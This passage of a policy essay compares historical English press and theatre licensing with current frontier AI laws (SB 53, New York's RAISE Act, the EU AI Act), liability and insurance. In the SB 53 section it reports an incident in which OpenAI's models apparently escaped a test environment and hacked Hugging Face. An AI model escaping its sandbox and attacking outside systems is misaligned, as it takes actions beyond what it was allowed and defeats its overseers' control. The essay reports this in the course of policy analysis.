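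Publishers still had to enter a title in the Stationers' register if they wanted to use the Act's penalties against pirates, but no official had to approve the contents. Anyone could now own the rights, including people outside the Company. Parliament expected the Company to resist and tried to provide a remedy for anyone whose title its clerk refused to enter, but Deazley points out that a drafting mistake gave the remedy to the clerk instead.

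Historians disagree about who gained from the statute. Willinsky (2017), in *When the Law Advances Access to Learning*, sees the influence of Locke, who had wanted limited terms and free copies for university libraries. Feather considers the statute's references to learning "window dressing" and thinks a few London firms kept control of the trade. Those firms continued to claim perpetual rights until the House of Lords ruled against them in 1774. But the statute shows that the state could protect property in books without a censor, so it had chosen to combine the two in the past.

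### Output after 1695

New newspapers appeared almost as soon as the 1662 Act expired on 3 May 1695. The *Flying Post* had reached its second issue by 11 May, according to Walker's *The Newspaper Press in the Reign of William III* (1974). The *Daily Courant*, England's first daily newspaper, followed in March 1702.

Robertson's 2020 count of surviving titles includes every edition and every country in the *English Short Title Catalogue*, though most of the works came from Britain and Ireland.

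| Date | Titles | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1670 | 1,434 | Licensing in force |
| 1687 | 1,457 | Licensing in force |
| 1691–94, yearly average | 1,749 | Licensing in force, with fierce debate after the Revolution |
| 1715 | 3,001 | No licensing; a new king and a Jacobite rising |
| 1718 | 2,112 | No licensing; fewer elections and pressure on Tory papers |

Output more than doubled between 1687 and 1715, but it then fell by 30 per cent in three years, even though licensing did not return. Parliament lengthened the maximum gap between elections from three years to seven in 1716, which left less to argue about, and the Whig government was prosecuting its opponents. Politics therefore explains a good deal of the rise as well. Demand was also growing. Literacy among London women, for example, rose from 22 per cent in 1670 to 56 per cent in 1730.

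Robertson estimates that the number of books printed per person rose from 4.3 in the second half of the seventeenth century to 6.9 in the first half of the eighteenth. Robertson assumes that the average print run grew from 500 to 600 copies. With 500 copies in both periods, the later figure would be 5.7, so almost half of the increase comes from assuming larger print runs.

The change in newspapers is easier to connect with licensing. Robertson cites a count of 64 periodicals that produced 367 issues in 1642, or about six each. In 1710, 19 periodicals produced just over 2,300 issues, or about 120 each. The papers of 1642 appeared when control of the press had collapsed, and most soon closed. By 1710, papers could build a regular readership because their owners did not need permission for each issue. Printing also spread beyond London, and the number of printers and booksellers in provincial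 towns grew faster than the towns did.

### Whether the predicted disorder came

Officials saw more publications they disliked after licensing ended. In the summer of 1695 the secretary of state, William Trumbull, wrote that London "swarmes with seditious Pamphletts". In 1702 Queen Anne blamed the end of licensing for offensive books, and the clergy did the same in 1711. Willinsky describes a great wave of piracy as well as sedition.

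Print sometimes contributed to violence. In 1709 the clergyman Henry Sacheverell preached against religious dissenters, and the printed sermon sold perhaps 100,000 copies. When Parliament put him on trial the next year, crowds wrecked dissenters' chapels in London. But the trial, as well as the sermon, provoked the crowds, and the government survived both these riots and the Jacobite rising of 1715.

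Heresy did not keep growing either. Works about Socinianism, which denies the Trinity, multiplied in the 1690s and then became less common, although no licenser was stopping them. Part of the increase that alarmed the clergy consisted of replies attacking Socinianism.

The defenders of licensing were therefore right to expect more objectionable books and mostly wrong about the consequences. Their mistake is good evidence that England could manage without a licenser, but not that it needed no controls, because prosecution and taxes continued.

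### The licenser who stayed in the theatre

Plays, by contrast, needed approval beforehand. Parliament imposed this rule on every new play in 1737 at the urging of the prime minister, Robert Walpole, who was tired of being mocked on stage. Theatres had to send the script to the Lord Chamberlain, a royal official, at least fourteen days before the first performance. He could forbid the performance without giving a reason. A theatre that went ahead risked a £50 fine and the loss of its own licence.

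Theatre licensing was much easier to enforce than press licensing because a theatre needs a building, an advertised time and an audience. The 1737 Act also confined legal drama mainly to a few London theatres. In that respect, frontier AI companies are more like theatres than secret printers.

The ban usually applied only to performance, so a play could be printed without the permission it needed for the stage. Henry Brooke's *Gustavus Vasa*, which the Lord Chamberlain banned in 1739, sold well as a book. Bernard Shaw published *Mrs Warren's Profession*, his play about a brothel owner, in 1898, but British theatres could not perform it publicly until 1925. Officials could defend the difference by arguing, as Oldmixon had about ballads, that a crowd reacts faster than a reader.

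Theatre managers often liked the system because an approved play was less likely to get them prosecuted, but playwrights complained. An AI company might similarly welcome a licence that served as a defence in court, even if it left researchers and users worse off.

### California's disclosure law

Several governments now regulate frontier AI without requiring permission to release a model. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek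 up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may expose the public to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

An early test of California's SB 53 went badly. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, thinks this was a mistake. The law's definitions are narrow. For instance, losing control of a model is reportable only if it kills or injures someone.

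Locke's requirement that a known person be answerable was easy to meet here, because everyone knew which company's models they were. It was harder to find a rule that the company had broken. Ordinary computer-crime law would not easily apply, since it usually requires a person who meant to break in.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That month the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation, and on 29 September he served the company with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). An investigation can establish what happened, but it deters other companies only if they expect a penalty to follow.

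Anyone could see a printer's name on a title page, but a company's failure to follow its safety framework may be visible only to its staff, which makes whistleblowers important. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees SB 53 protects. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature also dropped liability provisions after industry lobbying.

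### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles the California law, but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so the state has not yet enforced it. Illinois has passed a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three.

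The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. It does not have to wait for approval, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

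These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026. Companies whose models were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to make those models comply. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether the penalties deter anyone.

The European penalties are at least large enough to matter. A company has a financial reason to obey if

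q × F > G

where q is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it, F is the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a month early, and has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine would cost it $0.5 million on average, so breaking the rule would pay. The European maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million, or $300 million on average. Bad publicity and lost customers would add to both figures, but California's fine alone gives a rich company little reason to delay.

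### Liability and insurance

Liability lets victims enforce the rules themselves. In most American cases, they must show that a developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. This is feasible when someone misuses a hosted model, because the company usually has records of the conversation. But if an anonymous attacker uses an open-weight model on his own computer, the victim may never learn which model it was.

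Locke's imprint rule suggests a partial solution. A website that hosts models could be held responsible for an illegal one unless it could identify the person who uploaded it. That would discourage anonymous uploads, but cautious sites might also remove lawful models, just as a printer who was responsible for every pamphlet had a reason to turn away bold authors. The rule would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

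In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the most prominent American chatbot case, a lawsuit over the suicide of a Florida teenager, so it ended without a judgment on liability. A settlement can compensate a family, but other developers still don't know what a court would have required.

A revised EU directive on defective products will make some claims against software developers easier. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person will have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the developer was careless. The directive exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

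Insurance could help where a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. The American nuclear industry has worked this way since 1957. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute to a shared fund if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, and the law caps their total liability. An insurer can also require precautions and charge careless customers more.

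To set a premium, an insurer needs some idea of how often disasters happen, and nobody has that for frontier AI. Some insurers are already reducing their cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a government made insurance compulsory and no insurer would sell it, a developer could not release its model. Insurers would then be acting as private licensers, with no duty to explain a refusal or hear an appeal.

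| Rule | Is there someone to answer? | Can anyone judge the harm afterwards? | Does the penalty deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, a known large developer | Only partly, because the definitions are narrow | Weakly |
| RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Partly, through incident reports | Weakly |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the developer does business in Europe | Yes, in many cases, because officials can test the model | Probably, if the Commission uses its powers |
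| Incident reporting | Yes, if the developer detects the incident | Yes, if the report arrives in time | Only through fines for not reporting |
| Liability | Often for hosted models, rarely for anonymous users | Yes, if the victim can prove the cause | Up to what the developer can pay |
| Insurance | Yes, the insured developer | The insurer has to estimate it beforehand | Only if the price reflects the risk |

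None of these rules works well against an irreversible catastrophe, because a court's judgment would come too late. For fraud, bad advice or a hacked website, a court can still order compensation for the victim and warn other companies. Most harm from AI so far has been of this kind, which is a good reason to make punishment afterwards the general rule and to require permission beforehand only for exceptional dangers.

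### Disclosure for all, permission for a few

A mixed law could make every frontier developer publish its framework and test results but require permission only for models that exceed a published limit for a listed danger. If developers released 40 frontier models a year and four exceeded a limit, officials would decide on those four, and the other 36 could go on sale without waiting.

Requiring permission beforehand for fewer things would reduce the incentive to evade licensing. In 1696 George Ridpath, who wrote and owned the *Flying Post*, told the MP Robert Harley that licensing delays had ruined the market for news. He thought booksellers had turned to illegal works to make up the loss. Ridpath was trying to save his own newspaper from a new licensing bill, but his argument is plausible for anything that loses value quickly, including an AI model.

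A mixed law has the weakness of giving developers a reason to test gently, since a bad result delays release. Officials could retest a random sample of the models reported as safe. If they retested ten of the 36, a developer that hid a bad result would have about a 28 per cent chance of getting caught, assuming the retest always found it. The fine would then have to exceed $180 million to outweigh a gain of $50 million. Disclosure can replace most licensing only if fines are large enough to make lying unprofitable.

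### Laws with an end date

Stage licensing lasted far longer than press licensing, partly because of how Parliament wrote the two laws. The stage Act of 1737 had no expiry date, so Walpole's licensing system remained in place after he fell from power in 1742, until Parliament abolished it in 1968. The press Act of 1662 was supposed to last two years, so its supporters had to keep returning to Parliament to renew it. The reference publisher EBSCO notes that each of the last extensions drew more complaints.

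An expiry date can take decades to end a law, though. Through renewals and one revival, the two-year Act was in force for about 27 of the 33 years after it passed. Similarly, the British Parliament rushed through the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, then kept renewing and replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001. Legislators rarely want to be responsible for dropping a security measure if an attack follows.

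A useful safety law can also lapse by accident while the danger it addresses remains. In July 2023, the American programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists expired. The House of Representatives had voted almost unanimously to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

For AI, a legislature could make the disclosure duties permanent and let only the power to refuse a release expire, perhaps after three years. If renewal failed by accident, officials would still receive test results and incident reports. Before a renewal vote, the regulator should have to publish every refusal and delay, and any evidence that they prevented harm. The vote should be separate from other business. Otherwise a government could attach the power to a budget that legislators are afraid to reject, much as the Lords attached press licensing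 to another bill in 1695.
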